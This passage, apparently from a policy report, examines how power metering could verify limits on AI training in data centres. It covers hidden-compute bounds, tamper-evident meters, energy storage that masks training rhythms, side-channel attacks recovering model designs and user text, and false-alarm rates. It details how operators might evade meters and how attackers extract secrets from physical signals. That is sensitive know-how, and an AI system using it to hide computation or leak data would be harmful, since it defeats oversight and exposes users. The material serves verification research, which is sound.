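Re-execution helps very little if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed. The verifier measures energy per operation at its own clock speed, but the operator may have run the same work at a lower voltage. If voltage alone can change the energy per operation by a factor of 1.5, work that takes 2.19 picojoules per operation on the verifier's machine might have taken only 1.46 on the operator's. With that range, *s* is about 1.4 and the worst case is still close to 1.

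Kimpson and colleagues name several ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't forge, the site could lock its clocks under an agreed policy, or an antenna near the rack could pick up radio emissions from circuits switching at that frequency. The antenna is attractive because it would not rely on the operator's software. Knowing the clock speed would also reveal the voltage. None of these methods is ready for use, so for now the realistic bound for a verifier with a meter and re-execution is near 1 rather than 0.34.

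The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from measurements on one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. The researchers converted the layer to 8-bit arithmetic and ran it on real text. In the two configurations they tested, each added operation used 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules, compared with 0.53 for multiplying zeros. If hidden work always uses at least 2.53 picojoules per operation (the lower confidence limit for the configuration that used less energy), the same spare energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

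However, the verifier cannot check that the hidden work is of this kind. An operator might find useful calculations that use less energy, perhaps with another model or energy-saving software. Two configurations of one layer are also a small sample. Kimpson and colleagues present the result as a conditional case study. A more cautious verifier could assume only that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format. Together with re-execution at a known clock, that assumption gives a β of 0.23.

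The last step excludes the overhead of a cold card. A card that works throughout the period keeps data in memory, and the lowest reading in that state was 73.4 watts instead of 62.9. This narrows the range of overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and reduces β from 0.071 to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of what remains. If the verifier could measure overhead directly on site, leaving only the meter's 5% error, the bound would fall to 0.030.

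At such low values, the meter's accuracy matters. Kimpson and colleagues read energy use from the A100's own counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not in an inspection. Random noise in an outside meter would average out over weeks, but a constant error would not. For a card drawing 400 watts, an unnoticed 5% error is 20 watts, which would add about 0.025 to the bound of 0.059. A meter further upstream would also measure the power lost in conversion and used for cooling, and the verifier would have to allow for variation in both.

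### From one chip to a whole site

All of these values are for a single A100. Kimpson and colleagues do not give a bound for many chips, so applying these values to a data centre is an extrapolation, though it does give a sense of scale.

Suppose a site has 10,000 A100s, each with a capacity of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total of 3.12 × 10¹⁸. If the operator could hide 0.41 of each chip's capacity, it could accumulate 10²⁶ undeclared operations in about 900 days. It would take about 320 days at the worst-case value of 1.16, and about 560 days for hidden 16-bit training, which has a β of 0.66.

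Re-execution at a known clock would raise the time to about three years, and meeting every condition in the table would raise it to about 17 years. A site with ten times as many chips would need a tenth of the time. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ operations, which governments might prefer as training becomes more efficient, would also cut the time to a tenth. With both changes, a site with 100,000 A100s could complete a forbidden run in about two months, even at a β of 0.059.

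The real figures for a site could be higher or lower. A training run spread over many chips needs time and energy to exchange data between them, which the single-chip bound leaves out. The bound also assumes that the operator can use every chip's spare capacity with the least energy per operation, which would be difficult to organise around thousands of ordinary jobs.

However, an operator with many chips can choose how to distribute the declared work among them and which number formats each chip uses. For example, it could load some chips fully and leave others mostly free. A meter on the building would record only their combined energy, and deliberate energy savings would add up in that total, while random differences between chips would largely cancel. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate the bound when the operator can choose the distribution.

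## What would make a sealed meter's readings trustworthy?

Every proposal for an outside meter assumes that the operator can't interfere with the meter. In the simulations behind *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the verifier owns a meter that shows signs of any tampering, but the operator controls the wiring and everything connected to it. Even an intact meter can therefore give misleading readings, because some power may reach the chips by another route, or a battery between the chips and the meter may flatten the load.

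### Metering every feed

A meter measures only the conductor it is attached to, so the verifier has to draw a boundary around the chips and meter every conductor that carries power across it.

In the H200 experiments, for example, the boundary was incomplete because Kimpson's probe, clamped around the auxiliary cable, missed the current that the card drew through its slot. The slot standard allows up to 75 watts, an eighth of the card's 600-watt rating. Missing this power hardly matters for recognising training, because the cable carries enough of the signal, but it matters much more for estimating computation. Under the most favourable assumptions, the hidden-compute bound for an A100 was 0.059, and 75 unmetered watts would add about 0.09 to it.

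A whole site can have several utility connections, backup generators, batteries and its own power station. Fortune (2026) reports that a 1.2-gigawatt off-grid plant, with gas turbines and Tesla batteries, will supply xAI's Colossus data centre. A meter on a utility line would record none of that power.

Meters at two levels of the same supply can check each other. Meta's 150-megawatt site, which *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes, has five buildings with 60 main switchboards between them. Each switchboard can supply about 3 megawatts, and smaller panels below it distribute up to 197.5 kilowatts each to the racks. With meters at both levels, the verifier can calculate

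unexplained power = switchboard reading − panel readings − cooling − expected losses

Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance to look for missing material. A lasting surplus would suggest an unmetered branch only if it exceeded the meters' error. An error of 1% on 3 megawatts is 30 kilowatts, less than the 49.2 kilowatts that Meta budgets for a rack of 36 GPUs. An error of 5% is 150 kilowatts, enough to power three such racks.

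The balance would still miss a generator wired directly to a rack. Inspectors would have to trace the wiring when they install the meters, and they could also measure heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water give a second estimate of power. Heating one kilogram of water per second by 10 °C takes about 42 kilowatts. This method is slow and rough, but it works no matter where the electricity comes from.

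### Position and calibration

The verifier also needs to know exactly where in the power path each meter sits. In Meta's planning figures, a rack draws 56.0 kilowatts of alternating current, which its power supplies convert into 52.8 kilowatts of direct current. Moving a meter from one side of the conversion to the other would change its reading by about 6%, even if the chips did the same work.

Meta's experience also shows why calibration matters. Each rack's power supplies report their own consumption, averaged over a second, which Meta logs every few seconds. Its engineers found these readings consistently too high when they compared them with an oscilloscope at a rack's input and with the panel sensors. They attribute this to differences in averaging and to cautious design, since a reading that is too low could lead to an overload. The 70th percentile of each minute's readings came closest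 to the panel sensors, and Meta now uses that figure.

This correction suits an operator who wants to avoid overloading a circuit, but it suits a verifier less well because a different pattern of work might need a different correction, and the panel sensors belong to the operator too.

A verifier could instead connect its own load with a known power draw, such as a bank of heaters. Running the heaters steadily would test whether the meter reads the right level. Switching them on and off once a second would test whether a rhythm like that of training steps reaches the meter. Inspectors would have to repeat both tests periodically because sensors drift.

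### Seals, signatures and clocks

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has been inside a device, though it does not keep them out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has relied on seals for decades, along with cameras and radiation detectors that it leaves running in nuclear plants owned by the countries it inspects. Its traditional metal seal joins the ends of a wire. The agency records the unique markings inside each metal seal before use and checks them against that record after an inspector removes the seal. Its electronic seals also record when someone opened them.

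At a data centre, the verifier would have to seal the meter's case, the sensor, the cable between them, and any point between the meter and the chips where someone could connect another supply. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems.

Digital signatures protect the readings after they leave the meter. The meter adds the time and a serial number to each reading, then signs it with a secret key stored inside the sealed case. The verifier can then tell if the operator has altered or deleted a reading, or copied one from an earlier day. However, a signature proves only that the meter produced the reading. If someone moved the clamp to another cable, the wrong readings would still carry valid signatures, so signatures can't replace seals.

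Accurate time stamps matter most when the verifier has to add up several feeds. Suppose two cables share a site's load equally and the clocks of their meters differ by *δ* seconds. In the total, a rhythm of *f* cycles a second keeps only this fraction of its strength:

|cos(π*fδ*)|

If power rises and falls once a second, a timing error of 0.1 seconds leaves 95% of that rhythm in the readings, and an error of 0.5 seconds cancels it completely. Either error would barely change the energy measured over a day.

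The operator also has reason to distrust the meter, which a rival government may have built. The verifier could bring a batch of identical meters and let the operator choose some at random to take apart before the rest go into service. The verifier could later remove installed meters at random and test them in its own laboratory. An operator might still practise tampering on a copy, which is a reason to keep the meter simple and to change its seals regularly.

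### Maintenance and missing readings

A store of spent nuclear fuel can stay sealed for years, but technicians in a data centre constantly replace failed parts. To open a sealed area, the operator would have to give notice and let an inspector or camera watch the work. Inspectors would then check the wiring, repeat the load test and attach new seals. In an emergency the technicians might have to break a seal first, and the verifier would investigate afterwards. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself.

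A gap in a power meter's record is a more serious problem than a gap in the monitoring of a nuclear plant, because a verifier can't go back and measure past power use. Inspectors who lose track of sealed nuclear material can measure it again, since it should still be there. The IAEA often protects important material with two independent devices so that it doesn't lose track when one fails. A data centre could do the same by putting two meters on each feed.

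For any remaining gap in the readings, the verifier could assume that every chip ran at full speed. An agreement could count those assumed operations against the operator's allowance, which would give the operator a reason to keep the meters working. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 H100s can perform 8.6 × 10²³ operations in a day, less than a tenth of a 10²⁵-operation limit, but with 100,000 chips, one day without readings would use up most of the limit.

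### Why operators smooth their power

Even a complete, accurate and secure meter may record a flat line, because many operators now smooth their power draw for reasons unrelated to inspection. Choukse and colleagues, who include engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, write that large training jobs can make power demand swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. If the swings match a natural frequency of a generator's shaft or a long transmission line, they can damage equipment or destabilise the grid. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off such an oscillation with a source of only about 200 megawatts. Utilities therefore limit how quickly and how far a site's demand may vary.

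One way to meet these limits is to store energy. A battery or capacitor charges while the chips wait for the network and discharges while they compute. To flatten a regular cycle completely, it needs to store

energy = *ρ* × (1 − *ρ*) × *D* × *T*

where *T* is the length of the cycle, *ρ* is the share of it spent computing, and *D* is the drop in power during the pause. Suppose an accelerator draws 1,000 watts for 0.7 seconds, then 700 watts for 0.3 seconds. It needs 0.7 × 0.3 × 300 × 1, or 63 joules.

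That is almost exactly what some current racks provide. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the GB300's power supplies store 65 joules per GPU. When NVIDIA tested them on a rack training a language model, peak demand fell by 30% and the variations in input power largely disappeared. Deeper or longer drops are harder to smooth. If a 1,000-watt chip stopped drawing power, 65 joules of storage would cover the drop for only 65 milliseconds, which agrees with *EasyRider*'s limit of about 60 milliseconds for these racks.

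NVIDIA says its next-generation Vera Rubin racks, due to ship in the second half of 2026, store 400 joules per GPU, six times as much as the current generation. By the formula above, this could flatten the same 30% drop in cycles of up to about six seconds, or three seconds if the chip drew twice as much power. The building-level tracker searches for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, most of which fall within that range. NVIDIA reports that the new system cuts peak current by up to 25%, but a verifier would need to know how much of the rhythm remains.

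Batteries can smooth slower changes. The *EasyRider* prototype, a 10-kilowatt unit for a single rack, spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over 30 seconds or more. S&P Global (2026) lists battery projects online or under construction at xAI's Colossus sites and at Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas. Fortune reports that GW Ranch, a planned off-grid site in West Texas, will have 1.8 gigawatts of batteries.

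Other methods keep the chips drawing power during the pauses, which wastes energy. NVIDIA's GB200 has a setting that keeps power above a chosen floor. Choukse and colleagues tested it on hardware with the floor at 65% of the chip's rated power. In a simulation based on a real training trace, a 90% floor raised energy use by 10.5%. Power still varies somewhat with that floor, because the chip can briefly exceed its rating by 10%.

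Software can do the same job by running extra calculations in the pauses. Meta's version adds up to 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another version, which responds within about five milliseconds and is already in use on the company's cloud. Oracle argues that software is needed because the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, however, consider the expected life of the GB200's smoothing feature reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, though they say only real use will show how long it lasts.

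### Metering behind the battery

The verifier can still detect the rhythm with a meter between the store and the chips, because storage smooths only the power entering the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* also suggests metering the store itself. Suppose that each second, the chips at a site draw 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds while computing and 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds while waiting, and a battery keeps the site's incoming power at a constant 91 megawatts. The battery supplies 9 megawatts while the chips compute and absorbs 21 while they wait. A meter on the battery therefore records a swing of 30 megawatts every second, even though a meter on the incoming line records no variation.

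This works well for large batteries outside the building. But Choukse and colleagues recommend putting storage in the racks, where it protects all the equipment further up the supply, and *EasyRider* takes the same approach. The verifier would then have to place a meter between each rack's power supplies and its computers. According to NVIDIA, the fluctuations remain on that side of the GB300's storage. Metering closer to the chips may be difficult, because the compute trays in Vera Rubin racks have no internal cables, so there may be nothing there for a probe like Kimpson's to clamp around.

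A more sensitive meter further away might also help. If a battery smoothed the load like a simple filter with a time constant of about ten seconds, it would leave 1.6% of a swing that repeats every second. A 30% swing would then shrink to about 0.5% of the load, roughly the random error of a single reading in the simulation. The tracker might still detect the rhythm, because it combines thousands of readings and the battery would also weaken competing frequencies, unless cooling equipment or other unsmoothed loads hid it. The simulation did not test this.

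Moving the meter does not help when the chips themselves run filler calculations during the pauses, because their own power draw is then flat. A fast probe might still distinguish these calculations from training, but neither H200 experiment included them.

Filler also makes it harder to estimate computation from energy. Choukse and colleagues point out that filler could be a useful, lower-priority job rather than meaningless arithmetic. A power meter can't show which one ran. An agreement could require operators to use energy storage instead. Otherwise, inspectors could examine the filler program and include it in their record of declared work.

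### A few guarded meters or thousands of probes?

Meta's site shows roughly how many instruments each position would require. The panel count is an estimate that assumes four racks per panel, and the last column assumes the racks contain enough energy storage to flatten the rhythm in their power draw.

| Position of the meter | Meters needed | GPUs behind each | Could record the rhythm despite storage in the racks? |
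|---|---|---|---|
| Building supply | At least 5 | 16,600 | No |
| Main switchboard | 60 | 1,400 | No |
| Panel | About 600 | 140 | No |
| Inside the rack, after the storage | About 2,300 | 36 | Yes |
| Each GPU | 83,000 | 1 | Yes |

Inspectors could guard 60 switchboards closely, with cameras, duplicate meters and frequent visits, but they could hardly do the same for 83,000 probes. If 1% of instruments failed each year, a site with a probe on every GPU would have more than two failures a day, and inspectors would have to decide each time whether someone had tampered with the probe. The switchboard meters together would have about one failure every 20 months.

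However, each switchboard meter is a more valuable target. By defeating one, an operator could hide the power used by 1,400 GPUs, which would otherwise require defeating 1,400 individual probes. If each attempt on a probe had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the operator's chance of never being discovered would be less than one in a million. The attempts might not be independent, though, because a flaw in the probes' shared software could let the operator defeat all the probes at once.

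A switchboard meter can measure total energy and perhaps detect one large synchronised run, but it can't show which chips were involved. A probe on a card can identify a much smaller job, though the type used on the H200 can't measure energy.

A verifier could permanently meter the switchboards and also check a random sample of cards with portable probes at short notice. If a tenth of the cards were secretly training, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. An operator might stop the hidden run when the inspectors arrived, but the switchboard meters would then record a sudden drop in power that the operator would have to explain.

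## Would the readings expose the operator's secrets?

A probe that records enough detail to recognise training might also reveal the design of the operator's model (the number, type and size of its layers), its weights, and the text that users send and receive. An operator might refuse probes on its cards for this reason alone, particularly if the verifier is a rival government. Security researchers have recovered some information of all three kinds from the physical signals of running chips, but mostly from small devices or single consumer cards, and often with the sensor much closer to the chip than a power meter would be.

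### What the power supply gives away

In the closest precedent for a probe on the cable, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a three-dollar sensor within millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and recorded the magnetic field, which varies with the current. They took 47,000 readings a second while the card ran neural networks, many of them for recognising images. For 40 of 64 test networks, they worked out the sequence of layers without error. They also reconstructed seven well-known designs and trained the reconstructions from scratch, and most were about as accurate as the originals. The cards were consumer and workstation models, and the method worked best with example recordings from the same model of card.

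Gargiulo and Kulp's training detector still worked well at about 38,000 readings a second, the slowest rate they tested. That is close to the rate at which Maia and colleagues recovered whole designs, so slowing the probe that far would do little to protect a model's design. It is not known whether Maia and colleagues' method would work on an H200 running a language model with billions of weights.

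Users' text seems safer from a meter on the supply cable. Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind and size of each operation, not on the numbers the card was processing. However, an A100's power does change when the same calculation uses different numbers, so the current carries some trace of the data. Two ordinary prompts would probably differ far less than the extreme cases researchers have compared. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) lists attacks on ordinary processors and small embedded chips that recovered both weights and private inputs. Nobody appears to have tried this on the supply cable of a data-centre accelerator.

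A meter placed away from the card can still expose the operator's secrets. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, measured power at the USB and HDMI ports of a desktop computer. The ports share a power supply with the graphics card, and the power fluctuations were enough to identify the family of neural network the card was running.

Even slow readings can identify a model if the observer has a list of candidates. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used the power and temperature that an A40, a data-centre GPU, reports about itself, sampled about seven times a second for two minutes. They identified which of four families a language model belonged to 89% of the time on average, and within the two families that had more than one member, they told the models apart every time. The models were small, with at most about 3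 billion weights, and the method recognises only designs it has examples of. Power also changes with batch size and prompt length, so a model running in a busy service would be harder to identify. When the researchers reported the leak, NVIDIA replied that sensitive work should run with these readings switched off, which would leave a detector like Rahman and Tajdari's with no data.

### Signals from the chip itself

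Chips also emit radio waves, which an antenna can pick up without touching the machine. Xiao, Feng and colleagues recorded these waves from five consumer GPUs with equipment that fits in a backpack (*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, February 2026). They tested their method on 260 neural networks that were new to it. From a metre away, it identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and got 94% of the layers' settings, such as size, right. It still worked through a concrete wall and at up to six metres, but its accuracy collapsed at seven. A hall full of accelerators would produce many overlapping signals, and the researchers left language models that run on several GPUs to future work.

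Weights are much harder to recover. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, held a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network. Their basic method needed at least 100,000 recordings, with inputs they chose. They then aimed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a consumer card, running a language model with 1 billion weights. They could count the tokens it generated and found faint traces of the weights. They narrowed one weight down to a few candidates using 2 million recordings taken from a metre away through glass, but only by assuming they already knew seven of its neighbours. They say that exploiting this is not yet practical and that metal shielding would prevent it.

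The clearest evidence on text comes from a much simpler machine, the Raspberry Pi 5, which is a hobbyist's computer. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) fixed a probe beneath its processor while it ran a model of the same size. They identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model was generating. For words missing from their examples, their method ranked the right token in the top 100 of about 128,000 in 67% of cases. They could also reconstruct the rough meaning of users' prompts. Their recordings hold about 500 million readings a second, 50 times as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's. A data-centre accelerator would be a harder target because it performs far more operations in parallel and usually serves many users at once.

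A power meter on a cable records none of these radio signals, but a verifier may also want an antenna to measure the chips' clock speed, as Kimpson and colleagues suggested. Horvath and colleagues found their traces of the weights by tuning to one of the clock's frequencies, so an operator could reasonably insist that the receiver report only the clock speed.

### Text from the choice of experts

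Text might be easier to recover from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs text from these choices alone. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding random errors to the choices lowered that figure, but the decoder still recovered some of the text.

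They assumed that the attacker already knew every choice, rather than measuring a physical signal, and cited earlier work that inferred the choices from a GPU's internal counters. They also point out that operators often place experts on different GPUs, so an attacker might only need to observe which GPU is busy. A probe on every card would record this.

Serving many users at once would hide most of this information. When one user's token passes through a layer, 28 of the 32 experts are idle, and the pattern is easy to see. If 64 users' tokens are processed together and each is routed to experts at random, the chance that a given expert is idle is (28/32)⁶⁴, or about 1 in 5,000. Nearly every expert is then busy all the time, and an observer would have to measure small differences in how busy each one is. Real routing is less even, and nobody has tested how much text a set of current probes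 could recover from a busy server.

### What a slower meter can carry

A low sampling rate limits how much information a reading can contain, whatever method the attacker uses. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a standard formula, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, to hidden signals:

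bits per second ≤ *B* × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

*B* is the range of frequencies the meter can record, which is at most half its sampling rate. If the signal is 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, the limit at 38,000 readings a second is about 250,000 bits a second. At 2 readings a second, which is enough for the simulated building detector, the limit falls to about 13 bits a second.

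If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second for one user, and the text is so predictable that each token carries only 3 bits of information, the text carries 150 bits a second, more than ten times what the slow meter can record. The weights are even safer, because copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights at 13 bits a second would take about 1,300 years. At the faster rate, according to the formula, it could take less than a month, although nobody has shown that the current in a cable contains the weights in a usable form.

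A model's design gets no such protection. The number of layers and their sizes take perhaps 100 bits to write down, and they stay the same for weeks, so an observer can collect evidence slowly. At a building's meter, the mixing of power draw from thousands of accelerators protects the design. The rhythm of the training steps is still visible, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that its frequency depends on the model's size, the batch size, the hardware and how the operator divides the work. An observer can't work out each of these from the frequency alone. A competitor with the readings could, however, see when a large run started, paused and finished, which a company might want to keep secret.

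| Readings per second | Detects training? | Model's design | Users' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 million, beside the chip | Not tested | Not tested at this rate | Partly recovered on a Raspberry Pi |
| 38,000 to 47,000, at the card's cable | Yes, on one H200 | Recovered on older consumer and workstation GPUs | Not tested |
| 10,000, after processing a radio signal | Not tested | Recovered on consumer GPUs | Not tested |
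| 7, from the card's own sensors | Yes, even at 1 a second, but with other signals besides power | Identified from a short list on an A40 | Too slow for full text |
| 2, at the building | Yes, in simulation | Not tested | Too slow for full text |

The table has no entries between 7 and 10,000 readings a second, and a probe on one card might offer a good compromise in that range. The phases of training differ most clearly below 200 cycles a second. Gargiulo and Kulp's timings suggest that one forward pass of a 14-billion-weight model might take about 0.17 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds per layer if the model has 40 layers. A device that stored 100 values a second would blur neighbouring layers together but still record about five values during a 50-millisecond update. With a Rogowski probe, the device would have to calculate the signal's strength before reducing it to 100 values a second.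 This is only an estimate, and someone would have to test both the detector and the attacks at that rate.

If the device discards the fast signal only by skipping readings, aliasing may carry some of that signal's information into the record. A filter in front of the recorder prevents this, and the operator can check the filter by feeding in test signals.

The operator must also consider deliberate leaks. The MIRI survey cites an experiment by Guri and colleagues in which software sent 1,000 bits a second along a power line by varying the load on a computer's processor. If the verifier's government could plant such software on the operator's machines, the government's own meter would receive the message. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. Even a meter taking 2 readings a second could in principle receive the key in about 20 seconds, although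 the software would have to control enough of the building's power for the changes to be noticeable.

### A sealed device that reports only an alarm

The verifier does not need to see the readings if a machine can check them. For data from taps on network cables, MIRI proposes either an automated check that keeps the data confidential or a third party that both sides trust. An automated check for power readings could be a sealed device that records the current, runs the detector, deletes the recording and sends only "alarm" or "no alarm". If it sent one answer every five seconds, it would transmit at most 0.2 bits per second.

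The calculation is small enough to run inside the metering device. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector classifies a recording from 30 numbers. At two bytes a reading, a five-second recording takes up about 100 megabytes, so a device with little more memory than that couldn't keep old ones. However, the published detectors have so far run on stored recordings, not inside such a device.

The operator would want to inspect the design for hidden memory or a transmitter, and the verifier for a way to suppress alarms. MIRI suggests embedding electronics in clear resin filled with reflective particles, whose positions inspectors record in advance. This would reveal later tampering, but not a flaw added during manufacture, so random teardowns would still be necessary.

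An operator who knows how the verifier's detector works can practise evading it. MIRI recommends keeping the exact sensitivity of some sensors secret, so that a cheater can't tell what would go undetected. An operator would probably not accept that secrecy for a sensor attached to its most valuable machines, since it would have no way to judge what the sensor might reveal. A filter that both sides have tested might resolve this, because the operator would know the most information that any equipment behind it could receive.

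The declared-work check is harder to seal because it needs recordings of the operator's actual jobs. The device could make these recordings and fit the detector internally, without anyone seeing them. But then nobody could check the recordings for hidden training, and the verifier would have to rely on test runs of known training to expose a silent failure.

### When someone has to examine the trace

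An alarm is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the device reports one and the operator blames a software update. If the device has deleted the recording, neither the verifier nor an honest operator can show whether the explanation is true. If the device has kept the recording, it holds the details that the seal was meant to protect.

One compromise is to encrypt the recording and split the key between the operator and the verifier, so that neither can open it alone. The device could keep only the few minutes around an alarm and delete them after a fixed period. Either side could still block an investigation by withholding its half of the key, so the two sides would have to agree on the consequences of refusing. They would also have to fix the alarm threshold in advance, because a verifier who wanted to study the operator's models could otherwise set it low and demand to open a recording after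 every false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-second window, a single card would produce about seven false alarms an hour.

The device could also run further checks without showing anyone the trace. If the operator blames the alarm on an update, the operator could run the updated software in front of inspectors, and the device could report whether the new recording matches the stored one. A mismatch would not prove that the operator had lied, because in Kimpson's experiment short recordings of the same kind of work often looked different a few days later. A neutral laboratory could examine the trace more thoroughly, but rival governments might struggle to find one they both trust.

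The conflict is much milder for a building's meter. Five minutes of readings at 2 per second give 600 numbers, which show the site's total power and perhaps one repeating pattern. An operator could share them with little risk to its model or its users, and both sides could analyze the same data independently.

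## How close is power metering to use in real data centres?

Power metering is still at the laboratory stage. Researchers have put a current probe on one H200, read the built-in sensors of machines with up to eight GPUs, and simulated the power draw of whole buildings. In every case they ran or simulated the jobs themselves, including those meant to deceive a verifier. A proper trial would need an operator running its usual workloads, a verifier who doesn't know what the chips are doing, and preferably a separate team trying to cheat. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programmes among the remaining steps, and none of the 2026 experiments was a pilot programme.

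If an agreement requires an operator to switch its chips off, checking compliance needs hardly any research, because the verifier only has to confirm that the chips draw no power. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year, as long as the verifier knows about any generators on the site. They see it as a measure for emergencies, because a data centre without power can't do its permitted work either.

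### A shared test bench

Both experiments with a current probe used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, whose Side Channel Cloud service offers GPUs with measuring instruments already attached for AI security research. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, a page recruiting fellows for Kulp's research group, describes a similar bench: a data-centre GPU with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Researchers can read these sensors from the same program that starts training or inference, so they can easily match each reading to the code that caused it.

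Such benches make experiments quicker, but an inspector would not have the code or know when each job started. The two H200 experiments are also less independent than they look, because they shared a bench and used the same model of card at the same host. An obvious next step would be to repeat them on a second H200, and then on a full server. Other groups can already test new detectors on the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson published, but they would need a bench to test a new disguise.

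### Development time and cost

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long various checks would take to develop, assuming strong political support:

| Check | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a data centre is switched off | High | Under 1 year |
| Limiting the network links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and similar readings with a recorded baseline | High | Under 2 years |
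| Telling training from inference by how busy the chips are | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Adding up all verified chip use | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Adding secure processors beside the AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Kimpson's test of the baseline method, published two years later, covered one card and one small model. The estimate may still have been right, because it assumed support that was mostly missing. In early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work. The funding they mention is modest: $4.1 million in 2024 for secure processors of the kind in the table, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

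Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then having the best available attackers, perhaps from intelligence agencies, try to defeat the system before anyone manufactures it in quantity. They say power metering still needs suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and a way to predict the power trace of a declared job, among other things. The H200 experiments made some progress on sensors by showing that a commercial probe can pick up the signal. Kimpson avoided the prediction problem by recording the declared work instead.

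The cost is harder to estimate. Kimpson names his probe and recorder but gives no prices, and the installed cost would depend on seals and enclosures that engineers have yet to design. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so every $300 spent on metering a card would add 1% to its cost. At $300 each, metering 4 million cards would cost $1.2 billion, a hundredth of what it would cost to replace them with more secure ones.

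The sensor could be a small part of the cost, since Maia and colleagues recovered model designs with a three-dollar one. Installation, seals and inspectors' time would probably cost more. Gargiulo and Kulp add that the probes would need their own regulation. Putting a sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of them, while one per rack would be much cheaper but have a larger margin of error.

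### The alarm load

Even cheap probes would be useless if they produced more alarms than inspectors could investigate. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours on an idle card. At that rate, 10,000 idle cards would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour. If each took an inspector ten minutes, the site would need 200 inspectors on duty at all times. By comparison, Shavit's inspection scheme needed only about 232 inspectors for 10 million chips.

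One alarm is too few to establish a rate. The 95% upper limit for idle cards is 0.6 alarms an hour per card, or 6,000 an hour across the site. For cards running declared decode, the limit is 6.3 an hour per card, or 63,000 across the site. It is much higher because Kimpson tested so little decode. The true figure could also be close to zero. When he varied the number of flags needed to start an alarm, the same recordings produced at most two alarms on decode and four on idle.

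A more practical target might be one false alarm per card per year, which would give a site of 10,000 cards about 27 a day. To show with 95% confidence that a detector met this target, researchers would need about three card-years of permitted work without an alarm. A hundred cards could provide that in 11 days, which should be easy for a cloud company that wanted to help. The recordings would have to include the site's normal mix of work, because data from idle cards would show very little about how often the detector would raise false alarms at a busy chatbot service.

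### Combining cards

A large training run occupies thousands of cards, so a verifier could also reduce the number of alarms by responding only when several cards in one server trigger them at the same time.

Suppose each card spends 0.1% of its time in false alarm, the upper end of Kimpson's range for an idle card. At any moment, about 10 of the 10,000 cards would be in alarm. Now suppose the site has 1,250 servers with eight cards each, and the verifier responds only to three or more simultaneous alarms in one server. If the cards err independently, the chance that a given server meets this condition at a given moment is about

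56 × 0.001³ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻⁸

where 56 is the number of ways to choose three cards from eight. Across the whole site, false alarms would then last a total of about 37 minutes a year.

Detection errors on cards in the same server are unlikely to be independent, because the cards run the same software, share a cooling system and often start jobs together. The only decode windows that Kimpson's detector wrongly flagged were the first in a run, so it might flag eight cards at once when they all start the same job. A software update could cause errors on thousands of cards.

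Even slight correlation removes most of the benefit. If 5% of each card's false alarms came from causes that affected the whole server, the chance of a server false alarm would be at least 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, almost 900 times higher. The site would then have a server in false alarm about 6% of the time. That is still much better than having ten cards in alarm at every moment, but requiring four or five cards instead of three would hardly help, because a shared cause sets them all off.

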